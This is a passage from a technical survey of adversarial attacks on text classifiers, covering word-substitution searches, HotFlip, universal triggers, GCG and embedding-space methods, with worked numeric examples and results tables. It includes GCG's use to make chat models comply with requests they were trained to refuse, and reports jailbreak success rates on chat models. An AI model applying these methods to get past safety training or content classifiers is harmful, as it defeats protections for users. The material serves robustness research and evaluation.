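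All the classifiers in this section are versions of BERT, which dates from 2018, or smaller and older networks, so the success rates are a poor guide to how a current large language model would perform as a classifier. The query formula applies to any model that returns scores.

### Does the ranking matter?

To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random. BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews was then 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking, so the ranking seems essential.

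In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) found a much smaller effect on the same kind of reviews. With one set of substitutes, ranking by deletion succeeded on 54.0% of texts and random order on 53.4%. This is probably because they let the search continue through the whole text, whereas Jin and colleagues allowed only about three changes in a twenty-word review. The order matters less when a search may change every word. It can still matter in long texts. On reviews from the business directory Yelp, with a larger set of substitutes, ranking by deletion succeeded on 91.9% and random order on 72.3%.

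Deleting a word is also a crude way to measure its importance. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, object that deletion changes the meaning of the text, so it is unclear what causes the drop in score. Removing "dull" to leave "The plot was and the acting poor" also makes the sentence ungrammatical, which may itself affect the score. Some methods replace the word with a placeholder, which Yoo and colleagues found works about as well as deletion. A tester with full access to the model can rank the words by gradient instead.

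### Synonyms from embeddings and dictionaries

Ordinary embeddings are a poor source of synonyms because they place words that occur in similar contexts close together, even antonyms such as "good" and "bad", which both occur before "film". *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) describes the adjustment that TextFooler relies on. The method starts with trained embeddings and lists of known synonyms and antonyms. An optimiser then moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart, while keeping words near their original neighbours where possible. This takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

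Other methods look up substitutes in a database. PWWS uses WordNet, which lists the synonyms of English words. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) uses HowNet, which describes each sense of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. Words with the same sememes can replace each other, but they may not be synonyms, because HowNet has so few sememes for so many words.

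The choice of source has a large effect on the success rate. When Yoo and colleagues ran the deletion-ranking search against BERT on short film reviews, it succeeded on 17.0% of texts with neighbours from the adjusted embeddings, 53.6% with HowNet and 54.0% with WordNet. Part of the gap comes from a strict word-similarity test that they applied to the embedding neighbours but not to words from the databases, because they assumed that words from a curated source are similar enough.

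None of these sources takes the rest of the sentence into account. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym list may suggest "broke" for "poor". TextFooler's sentence filter is meant to catch such errors. Without it, the search changed "melrose place" in one review to "melrose mise" instead of "melrose spot". Removing the filter also made the attack look better, since it lowered BERT's accuracy under attack on the short reviews from 11.5% to 6.2% and the average number of queries from 166 to 131.

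### Words from a masked language model

A masked language model such as BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them, so it can suggest substitutes that fit the sentence. Three methods published in 2020 use this ability: BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues), BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan), and CLARE (Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*).

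A word that fits the gap may still reverse the meaning. In training, the model learns which words are probable in a gap, and opposites are often about equally probable. Once the method has hidden the original word, the model has no information about which of two opposites stood there. An attack makes the problem worse because it picks the candidate that most lowers the score of the correct label, which for a positive review is likely to be a negative word.

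The three methods deal with this in different ways:

| Method | How it gets candidates | Edits | Protection against changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | BERT reads the text with the original word still in place | Replace | Sentence similarity; a list of antonyms, for sentiment tasks only |
| BAE | BERT fills a gap | Replace, insert | Sentence similarity; same part of speech for replacements |
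| CLARE | A small version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fills a gap | Replace, insert, merge two words into one | Sentence similarity |

BERT-Attack gets better candidates by leaving the word in place rather than hiding it. If it hid "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Leaving the word in place also requires only one run of BERT for the whole text. But BERT-Attack uses its antonym list only for sentiment tasks, so in entailment tasks it can replace "outdoors" with "indoors" and turn a statement that follows from another into one that contradicts it.

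Other kinds of language model can also suggest replacements that change a sentence's meaning. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, used two models, one reading forwards and one backwards, to propose words, but did not require a replacement to mean the same as the original. In one of their examples, a man is holding a microphone in front of his mouth, so it follows that he has a device near his mouth. Their method changed "mouth" to "car", and the classifier changed its answer from "entailment" to "neutral", which is correct for the new sentence.

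BERT-Attack did better than TextFooler in the comparison by Li, Ma and colleagues. On Yelp reviews, BERT-Attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 5.1% with 273 queries, while TextFooler lowered it to 6.6% with 743. On IMDB, BERT-Attack lowered it to 11.4% with 454 queries, and TextFooler to 13.6% with 1,134. BERT-Attack probably needed fewer queries in large part because it changed fewer words (4.1% on Yelp, compared with 12.8% for TextFooler).

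Using a masked language model to propose words doesn't always make an attack stronger. When BAE could only replace words, it lowered BERT's accuracy less than TextFooler did on all four sentiment datasets that Garg and Ramakrishnan tried. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 44.1% under BAE and 30.7% under TextFooler. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest this is because the model proposing the words and the model under attack both started as the same BERT. When BAE could both replace a word and insert one at the same position, accuracy on the film reviews fell to 19.2%.

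CLARE scores every kind of edit at every position and chooses the position and the new word together, whereas BERT-Attack and BAE choose the position first, regardless of which words are available. In tests on news articles, CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of texts, BERT-Attack on 63.4% and TextFooler on 56.1%. The average perplexity was 63 for the original texts, 86 for CLARE's, 91 for BERT-Attack's and 331 for TextFooler's. But scoring every edit in advance takes many queries. With ten candidates for each of three edits at eight positions, CLARE would use 3 × 8 × 10 = 240 queries on the example sentence before making its first change.

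TextFooler's 56.1% is also far below the 87% success rate in its own paper, where BERT's accuracy on the same news dataset fell from 94.2% to 12.5%. Differences in the similarity filters or in the choice of texts may explain this. A single filter can have a large effect. When Li, Zhang and colleagues added a language model to TextFooler to reject words that didn't fit, perplexity on Yelp reviews fell from 163 to 90, but the success rate fell from 77% to 34%.

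### Greedy, genetic and swarm search

TextFooler visits each word once and never revises a choice. At each step, an ordinary greedy search tries every substitute at every remaining position and makes the best single change. In the example, with ten substitutes for each of the four content words, three changes take up to 1 + 40 + 30 + 20 = 91 queries, compared with 39 for TextFooler. Beam search keeps several of the best versions at each step and extends all of them. If it keeps eight, the same three changes take up to 1 + 40 + 8 × 30 + 8 × 20 = 441 queries.

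Genetic search works with a whole population of edited texts. In the version by Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, it goes as follows:

1. Make 60 copies of the text and change one randomly chosen word in each, picking the substitute that most raises the score of the wrong label.
2. Stop if any copy fools the model.
3. Otherwise pick pairs of parents, favouring those with a higher score for the wrong label, and build a child from each pair by taking every word from one parent or the other at random.
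4. Change one more word in each child, keep the best text of the old generation, and return to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

If one parent contains "tedious" and "poor" and the other "dull" and "weak", a child may contain "tedious" and "weak", so the search can find word changes that work only in combination. Against networks older than BERT, the search succeeded on 97% of film reviews and 70% of entailment pairs. Applying the same word changes one after another, without a population, succeeded on only 52% of the reviews.

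Particle swarm search also keeps a population of texts, but instead of producing children from parents, it records the best version so far of each text and the best version in the whole swarm. At every step, it changes a word in each text, then copies in some words from that text's best version and some from the swarm's best version.

Yoo and colleagues compared these searches using the same substitutes and filters for each. The table gives their results for attacks on BERT with substitutes from WordNet. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

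| Search | Success on short film reviews | Queries | Success on Yelp reviews | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 54.0% | 40 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy over all positions | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, eight versions | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

On short texts, beam search does as well as the population methods with a fraction of the queries. On long texts, particle swarm search finds the most adversarial texts but uses about 120 times as many queries as ranking by deletion. There is little reason to use genetic search, which beat beam search on success rate in only one of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and substitutes tested.

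These differences affect how to interpret a robustness figure. A model that withstands TextFooler's search on 46% of Yelp reviews withstands particle swarm search on only 25%, although both searches are allowed the same edits. Ranking by deletion also makes more changes than it needs to. On Yelp texts where every search succeeded, it changed 9.4% of the words and raised perplexity by 99%, while beam search changed 4.5% and raised perplexity by 46%. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and ranking for longer texts or when time is short.

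### Getting by with fewer queries

Later work has tried to use fewer queries in both of TextFooler's stages. Maheshwary and colleagues improved the ranking by multiplying two numbers for each word.

One number is an attention weight, which measures how much the word contributes to the answer of a separate model that they trained on different data. Computing it requires no queries to the target. The other number measures how much replacing the word can lower the target's score. To estimate this with few queries, they turn every permitted version of the text into a vector and record on which side of five random planes it lies. They group versions that lie on the same side of all five planes into one bucket, and query the target with only one version from each bucket. If "tedious", "boring" and "dreary" lead to nearly the same vector, one query covers all three.

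Maheshwary and colleagues report 75% fewer queries on average than earlier methods, for a loss of less than two percentage points in success rate. The saving depends heavily on the method they compare with. These are the results for BERT on IMDB reviews, where each row uses the older method's own substitutes and filters:

| Older method | Its queries | Its success | Queries with the new ranking | Success with the new ranking |
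|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 81,351 | 99.0% | 737 | 97.4% |
| Genetic | 7,945 | 66.3% | 379 | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 1,584 | 97.5% | 563 | 96.4% |
| TextFooler | 1,130 | 98.8% | 750 | 98.4% |

The method uses about 27% fewer queries than TextFooler on average over the six tests, but only 12% fewer for BERT on entailment. The modest reduction makes sense because TextFooler's ranking by deletion already takes just one query per word, and the buckets require at least one for each word that has substitutes. Most of the gain over TextFooler must come from a better order, which leaves fewer words to try. PWWS tests every synonym of every word before it changes anything, so the buckets remove many more queries compared with PWWS.

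In one of their checks, the attack took 851 queries per IMDB review when it ranked words by attention weights alone, but 508 when it took them in random order. This is puzzling because ranking by attention requires no queries to the target model. Random order succeeded on 90.5% of the reviews and changed 13.3% of the words, compared with 96.4% and 7.5% for the full method.

*BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps TextFooler's ranking but uses fewer queries to test substitutes. It records how far the score fell each time it tried a particular swap. When "dull" appears again in a later review, the method sorts the substitutes by their average effect and uses the one 30% of the way down the list as a benchmark. It then tries only the substitutes that a statistical test rates as better than the benchmark. If that leaves at most three of ten candidates for each word, the example sentence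 needs at most 1 + 8 + 3 × 3 = 18 queries instead of 39.

BufferSearch used 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler on average. On IMDB reviews, the count for BERT fell from 694 to 502, while accuracy after the attack was almost the same, at 11.7% against 11.2%. Because BufferSearch learns as it attacks more texts, it needs as many queries as TextFooler for the first ones, and the average depends on how many texts the tester runs and how similar they are. The deletions alone take about 200 queries for a 200-word review, before the first substitution. A method that samples at random skips the deletions and needed only 125 queries per IMDB review, but BERT's accuracy after the attack was still 62.8%.

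### Training a network to choose the substitutes

BufferSearch learns which swaps work by keeping records. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to propose swaps. They start from a copy of BERT and adjust only about 0.6 million of its 110 million parameters. During training, the network replaces randomly chosen tokens, and its reward is the fall in the probability the target assigns to the correct label. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward replacements more likely. It uses only the attacking network's gradients, so the method needs the target's scores but not its parameters.

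The attack resembles TextFooler. It ranks tokens by the effect of removing each one, selects the three most important, and tries up to 40 replacements from the network for each. The table gives the accuracy of BERT classifiers on three entailment test sets after the attack, with the average number of queries in brackets. As in the earlier studies, the attacks changed only the second sentence of each pair.

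| Test set | RL-ATTACK | Same network without training | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.0% (13) | 5.7% (18) | 4.0% (60) |
| MultiNLI, familiar types of text | 0.9% (15) | 3.0% (14) | 9.6% (78) |
| MultiNLI, other types of text | 0.8% (16) | 2.1% (32) | 8.3% (86) |

The query counts exclude training, which also runs the target model on many texts. This matters little to a tester with a local copy of the model, but someone paying for each query would have to add the training queries to the count.

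The untrained network already reduced BERT's accuracy to 6% or less, so training accounts for only a small part of the success. The rest probably comes from loose constraints, since the method has no synonym list or grammar check, and the reward in these tests did not include similarity in meaning. In one successful attack, it replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter "g", producing "peopleg". Readers would probably treat that as a typing error and assign the same label, but nothing prevents the method from substituting a word that changes the correct label.

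Chen and colleagues' comparison with older methods has other problems. They report that RL-ATTACK changed 5.1% of the text on SNLI and TextFooler 18.5%. The 5.1% probably counts the unedited first sentence as well, because the second sentence averages eight words and a single change is already about 12% of it. Their SNLI figure for BERT-Attack, 5.73%, may be a copying error, since it is identical to the figure for their own untrained network and Li, Ma and colleagues reported 7.4%.

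## Using gradients to choose which tokens to change

TextFooler and its successors have to run the model on every substitute they test. A tester who has the model's parameters can instead estimate the effect of every possible substitute from a single gradient. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) introduced this estimate for models that read text one character at a time, but it works just as well for words and pieces of words. Most later gradient-based methods that swap tokens build on it.

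### Estimating the effect of a swap

A short step along the gradient leads to an embedding that matches no word. HotFlip gets around this by considering only jumps that end on a real token. Suppose position i of the text holds token a, with embedding e_a, and g_i is the gradient of the loss at that position. Replacing a with token b changes the embedding by e_b − e_a, so by the same approximation as before the loss changes by about

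(e_b − e_a) · g_i.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose embeddings have only two numbers, "dull" is at (0.2, 0.5), and the gradient at its position is (0.8, −0.3). The candidates are "bleak", at (0.9, 0.1), and "slow", at (0.4, 0.9).

- For "bleak", the jump is (0.7, −0.4) and the estimate is 0.7 × 0.8 + (−0.4) × (−0.3) = 0.68.
- For "slow", the jump is (0.2, 0.4) and the estimate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.3) = 0.04.

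If the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 93%, its loss is about 0.07. Adding 0.68 to the loss would lower the probability to about 47%, enough to change the label, while adding 0.04 would lower it only to 89%. HotFlip would therefore choose "bleak".

Ebrahimi and colleagues derive the estimate from one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token present and a 0 for all the others. Multiplying it by the embedding table picks out one row, so the slope of the loss for entry b is e_b · g_i. The estimate is the slope for the new token minus the slope for the old one, which for "bleak" is 0.69 − 0.01 = 0.68. The old token's slope is the same for every candidate, so ranking the candidates takes only one multiplication of the embedding table by g_i.

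"The plot was dull and the acting poor" has eight tokens, and BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000, so there are about 8 × 30,000 = 240,000 possible single swaps. Testing each one with a forward pass would take four minutes at a thousand passes per second. An attacker with access to the gradient can rank them all after one forward and one backward pass. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses the estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the two together take about as much as three forward passes. Ranking the swaps also requires some multiplications, but *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) reports that these took less compute than a forward pass for every model attacked.

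### How good the estimate is

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same rate all the way from one token to the other. Embeddings of different tokens can be far apart, and the loss may bend in between. Suppose that the true change in the example also includes a curved part, −1.8 d₁² + d₂², where d₁ and d₂ are the two numbers in the jump. This part is flat at the starting point, so the gradient there contains no trace of it. The true changes are then:

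| Swap | Estimated change in loss | True change | Probability of "negative" after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" to "bleak" | 0.68 | −0.04 | 97% |
| "dull" to "slow" | 0.04 | 0.13 | 82% |

The swap with the high estimate makes the classifier more confident in the correct label, and the swap that seemed useless is the better one.

The ranking also tends to favour the swaps with the least reliable estimates. A candidate twice as far away as another in the same direction gets an estimate twice as high, but the straight-line assumption is more doubtful over the longer distance.

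Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, measured how well the ranking works in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They were looking for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the model, which is a different goal from fooling a classifier but uses the same estimate. When they sampled swaps from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, those near the top of the list were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When the researchers sampled from the whole vocabulary instead, better-ranked tokens did help more often.

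The estimate also missed many good swaps. When Cardoso and colleagues took candidates from the language model's predictions, some of the swaps that helped used tokens that the estimate ranked among the worst in the vocabulary, most of them punctuation and formatting tokens. The gradient is therefore useful for narrowing the vocabulary to a shortlist, but poor for picking the best token from that shortlist.

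### Making several changes

One swap is often not enough to change the label. Summing the estimates for several swaps from one gradient ignores how the swaps affect each other, so HotFlip computes a new gradient after each change. It uses beam search and scores each version of the text by the sum of its estimates so far.

With a beam of eight, making three changes to the example sentence takes 17 gradients: one for the original, eight after the first change and eight after the second. Running the model on the last eight versions to check whether any works brings the total computation to the equivalent of about 59 queries. The beam search described earlier tests each version exactly and takes up to 441 queries for three changes, even though it considers only ten substitutes for each of four words.

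HotFlip can also insert and delete characters. Deleting the "l" from "place" moves each later character one position to the left, which amounts to a series of swaps. HotFlip adds up the estimates for these swaps and divides by a number that grows with the length of the series, because otherwise long series would have an unfair advantage.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a character-level network that sorted news articles into four topics. They allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters, and only if the altered word was not in the vocabulary. The vocabulary rule prevents changes such as "moral" to "coral", which would give the sentence a new meaning. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of the articles. In an article about Soweto's hundredth birthday, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the network's label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. The changes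 affected people much less, with crowdworkers' median accuracy falling from 87.5% on the original articles to 85.7% on the altered ones.

Training on HotFlip's texts reduced the attack's success rate to 69.3%, while training on texts with random character changes reduced it only to 95.6%. To save time, Ebrahimi and colleagues made all the changes to each training text from a single gradient, so the network trained on a weaker attack than the beam search used to test it. They think this is the main reason the success rate stayed so high.

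### Triggers that work on any text

Wallace and colleagues used the estimate to search for universal triggers, short strings that cause the same mistake when added to almost any text. A tester needs gradients to find a trigger, but can then add it to new texts without another search. The same trigger often causes mistakes in other models too.

The search starts with a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of each text in a batch, for example positive film reviews. It tries to lower the loss for the wrong label, "negative", so the best swaps are now those with the lowest estimated loss. The search averages the gradient over the batch and uses it to rank every token for each position in the trigger. It then runs the model with each of the best candidates, perhaps 20 per position, and keeps those with the lowest actual loss. Wallace and colleagues found that checking more candidates this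 way greatly improved the results.

The search excluded words that express sentiment, since putting "awful" in front of a positive review might change its correct label. It produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered the accuracy of a small recurrent network on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Longer triggers worked better, with accuracy at 46% for one word and 13% for ten.

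The best-known result comes from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for the entailment task. Adding one word to the start of the second sentence lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. When the added word was "nobody", each of the three models tested classified at most 0.5% of these pairs correctly, and one classified 99.43% as contradictions.

These answers may not all have been wrong. Consider the pair "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is playing an instrument". Adding the trigger "nobody" changes the second sentence to "Nobody a man is playing an instrument". This is ungrammatical, but a reader might well take it to mean that nobody is playing, which would contradict the first sentence. Wallace and colleagues did not ask people to label the edited pairs. The trigger "championship" is more convincing evidence of model error, because it has no obvious bearing on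 whether the man is playing, and it too reduced accuracy to less than 1% on all three models.

Wallace and colleagues traced the triggers to the way people had written the dataset. Some words occur much more often in second sentences with one label, and "nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradiction. The models had learned these associations, which a tester could have found without gradients by counting words in the training data. Wallace and colleagues also added the words most typical of contradictions to entailment pairs. Adding "no" reduced one model's accuracy to 2.26%, and adding "tv" reduced it to 1.45%.

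Triggers were much less effective on pairs that really were contradictions, where accuracy stayed between 61% and 80%. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shared words to recognise entailment. A trigger has to be the same for every pair, so it cannot increase the number of words that two sentences share.

In reading comprehension, Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer and searched for words to put around it. One trigger made a model answer "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in the same trigger raised the success rate to 49.2%, so much of the effect came from the surrounding words. When they cut each question down to its first word, the trigger for "where" questions succeeded every time. The model apparently relied on finding text that resembled a place and made little use of the rest of the question. As with Jia and Liang's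 added sentences, these successes leave less doubt about the correct answer.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) relies even less on the accuracy of the estimate. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to make chat models comply with requests that they had been trained to refuse, but it can optimise any loss. Howe and colleagues applied it to classifiers. They added ten tokens to the end of a text and repeated the following steps:

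1. Run the model forwards and backwards to get the gradient of the loss for the wrong label at each of the ten positions.
2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the lowest estimates, which makes 2,560 possible swaps.
3. Pick 128 of these swaps at random.
4. Run the model on each of the 128 resulting texts, and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.

With a vocabulary of 30,000, there are 300,000 possible swaps in each round. The method uses the gradient to eliminate more than 99% of them, then chooses among a random sample of the rest by computing their exact losses. Sampling at random from the shortlist makes sense if, as Cardoso and colleagues found, a token's exact rank is a poor predictor of whether it will help.

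Each round takes 129 forward passes and one backward pass. Ten rounds take 1,290 forward passes, somewhat more than the 1,134 queries that TextFooler needed for the average IMDB review. Other uses of GCG take far more computation. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reports using 700 rounds of 700 candidates, or about 490,700 forward passes, to reconstruct a model's input from its output.

Howe and colleagues attacked classifiers built from two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, so the largest were more than a hundred times the size of BERT. On IMDB reviews, ten rounds of the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But larger models were not always harder to fool, and on a spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool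 than one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues found that GCG's success rate rose smoothly with the number of search rounds. They used ten rounds for three of their tasks and two for the other three, to keep the rates away from 0% and 100%. Their rates are therefore useful for comparing models on the same task but not for comparing tasks. Any report of GCG's success rate should include the number of rounds and candidates.

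GCG's results also depend on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from the same text, the final results typically differed by about a fifth of the strongest activation that the feature showed on ordinary text. The search always takes the best swap in its current sample, so an early choice can lead to a string that no single swap improves. The starting text also matters. Text written by a language model gave better results than random tokens in 62% of cases. A tester therefore learns less from one failed run than from several that start from different strings.

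On several tasks, five rounds of training on GCG's texts reduced the success rate from above 90% to below 20%. But when Howe and colleagues put the ten tokens at the start of the text instead of the end, none of the models kept much of this protection. Jia and Liang's retrained model had failed in the same way.

Howe and colleagues assumed that adding ten tokens leaves the correct label unchanged, and checked this by hand on a sample. The assumption holds by design for two of their tasks. In one, the model is instructed to compare two passwords and ignore anything after the second, so text added there cannot change the correct answer.

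The other tasks leave some room for doubt. In one example, the tokens added to an automatic email about a failed download include "debtors", "rheumatoid" and "pharmacological", which are typical of spam. Most readers would still recognise the email as a notice, but some might take the odd words as a sign of spam. In another example, the tokens added to a glowing review of a television comedy include "badly", "Built" and "production". The review is enthusiastic enough to stay positive, but the same words could make a lukewarm review negative.

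### Why the strings look strange

GCG's output usually mixes languages, scripts, punctuation and fragments of words. Cardoso and colleagues attribute this to the lack of constraints on which tokens may follow each other. The search minimises only the loss, which does not depend on whether a person could read the text. Almost all sequences of ten tokens are nonsense, so the one with the lowest loss is very likely to be nonsense too. Choosing one token at a time makes readable text even less likely, because a phrase may become readable only when two or three words change together.

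*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes the same effect in a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers. The researchers used GCG to find the two- and three-token answers with the highest and lowest scores, and many of the highest-scoring ones were ungrammatical.

A simple remedy is to limit the candidates before ranking them. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) attacked translation systems and allowed a word to change only into one of its ten nearest neighbours in embedding space. In a second version, they only swapped characters within a word, reasoning that people can usually still read the result, and required the altered word to be outside the vocabulary.

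Strict limits on word swaps can leave few adversarial examples to find. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words, they required each replacement to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original word and the same part of speech. They also did not allow changes to function words or swaps between forms of the same word. With one or two swaps, they fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. The successful changes were good, though. For example, a sarcastic review called "Enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" fooled the classifier but left the review just as negative.

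*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tried to make triggers readable without such strict limits. It used Wallace and colleagues' search but accepted only triggers that followed common patterns of parts of speech, such as an adverb followed by an adjective and a noun. It also subtracted a penalty for perplexity under the language model GPT-2 from the loss that the search was designed to increase. The table shows a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews with different triggers in front of them.

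| How they found the trigger | Trigger | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | – | 91.0% |
| Small step along the gradient, then the nearest word | "not its forefront" | 68.0% |
| Written by hand | "bad bad bad" | 37.8% |
| Wallace and colleagues' search | "sucks lifeless lifeless" | 8.6% |
| The same search with both constraints | "irredeemably disgusting garbage" | as low as 4% |

The second row shows why it is better to rank real tokens by the estimate than to move to a point in embedding space that may not match any token and then look for the nearest one. Arockiaraj and colleagues did not ban sentiment words, so the better result in the last row does not establish that triggers can be made readable without becoming less effective. A rave review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" contradicts itself, and a classifier that calls it negative has not clearly made a mistake.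 With sentiment words allowed, even a trigger that someone wrote in a few seconds removed more than half of the classifier's accuracy.

The perplexity penalty is also very weak. It subtracts 0.00005 for each point of perplexity, so an awkward phrase with a perplexity of 1,000 is penalized only 0.045 more than a fairly natural one with a perplexity of 100, while the classifier's loss ranges from 0 to about 5. The penalty matters only for extreme strings, whose perplexity can reach 100,000. The part-of-speech patterns probably contributed most to making the triggers readable.

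Cardoso and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text to GCG at four strengths. The stronger the penalty, the less the prompts activated the chosen feature, and a moderate penalty did not make it any easier for people to recognise the feature from the prompts. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) avoided the penalty by searching a text generator's internal representation, so that every candidate was close to natural English. Their triggers still lowered accuracy substantially, and were harder for both people and automatic tests to detect than earlier triggers.

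### Predicting the gradient

The methods so far need a backward pass for every new gradient. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, replace it with a guess. Part of the way through a forward pass, the model has already computed a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text at that point. Their method predicts the gradient g from the hidden state h with a linear formula,

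g ≈ A h + b.

The matrix A and the vector b come from fitting the formula by regression to exact gradients computed for a set of training texts. The paper proves that a linear formula gives the best possible prediction in an idealised, infinitely wide network. Real models have finite width, so the experiments have to show whether the prediction is good enough.

GCG can use the predicted gradient instead of the exact one to shortlist token swaps. The later steps stay the same, including the use of the exact loss to choose which swap to keep. Ciosek and colleagues tested this version on three open-weight chat models with harmful requests that the models should refuse. Its success rates were close to those of ordinary GCG, at 50.9% against 49.4% on one model, 19.4% against 17.2% on another and 4.4% against 5.0% on the third. It processed 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second.

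The speed-up is surprisingly large. In Howe and colleagues' setup, a round takes about as much computation as 131 forward passes, and the backward pass accounts for only two of them. A likely explanation is that a graphics processor can run many candidates in parallel but uses only part of its capacity to compute a single gradient, so the backward pass takes longer than its share of the computation suggests. If so, the gain depends on the hardware and the number of candidates, and a tester would have to time both versions to measure it.

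The predicted gradients are rough. In a separate experiment on one of the models, their cosine similarity to the exact gradients was between 0.33 and 0.43, and 59% to 65% of their numbers had the right sign, where guessing would give 50%. GCG can still work with them because it uses gradients only to shortlist swaps, which it then tests. Attacks that change the embeddings directly don't have this testing step. When Ciosek and colleagues used predicted gradients in a one-step attack on the embeddings, the success rate on one model fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, but the attack was so much faster that it still found about six times as many successes per second.

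The method also needs exact gradients to train its formula. For GCG, Ciosek and colleagues used 16,640 gradients. An attack of 25 rounds saves 25 backward passes, so it takes about 666 attacks to make up for the training, and their larger test had only 320 requests. For one of the attacks on embeddings, they timed the training and put the break-even point at between 1,280 and 2,113 texts. The formula applies only to the model, loss and kind of text it was trained on, and may need refitting whenever the model changes. The method therefore suits someone who attacks thousands of similar texts on a fixed model and has full access to that model, which is needed to get the hidden states and training gradients.

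## Optimising in embedding space and returning to words

HotFlip and GCG work only with real tokens and use the gradient to decide which swaps to try. A tester can instead replace each token with continuous numbers, adjust the numbers by gradient descent as if the text were an image, and then turn the result back into tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software library of text optimisers, call this approach continuous relaxation.

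The advantage of optimising in embedding space is that one gradient step can adjust every position in the text at once, whereas GCG changes one token per round. The weakness is that the optimised embeddings must then be converted back into tokens.

### The rounding problem

Most of these methods start from the margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct label minus its highest raw score for any other label. The model is wrong when this difference is negative, so the optimiser tries to lower the margin.

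Suppose the optimiser is changing the embedding at the position of "dull" and has reached a mix of the embeddings of "bleak" and "slow". Let t be the share of "slow" in the mix, and suppose the margin is 3 − 16t(1 − t).

| Embedding at the position | Margin | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| "bleak" (t = 0) | 3 | 95% |
| Half "bleak", half "slow" (t = 0.5) | −1 | 27% |
| "slow" (t = 1) | 3 | 95% |

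Gradient descent settles on the equal mix of the embeddings for "bleak" and "slow", which the model labels positive. But no word has that embedding, and rounding to either word restores the original label with 95% confidence. The model learned from the embeddings of real tokens, so its output at a point between two tokens need not resemble its output at either of them.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, found the same problem in a recent reasoning model. Moving an optimised embedding to the nearest token cancelled its effect, and neither adding noise nor rounding during the optimisation fully solved this.

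### GBDA: optimising a distribution over texts

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack), which optimises a probability distribution over possible texts instead of a single text.

GBDA keeps a matrix Θ with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. For "The plot was dull and the acting poor" and BERT's vocabulary, that is about 240,000 numbers, one for each swap that HotFlip would rank. A softmax turns each row into probabilities:

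π_ij = exp(Θ_ij) / Σ_v exp(Θ_iv).

At the start, every entry is 0 except the one for the original token, which is 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a value of 12 gives the original token a probability of 84%, and 15 gives it 99%.

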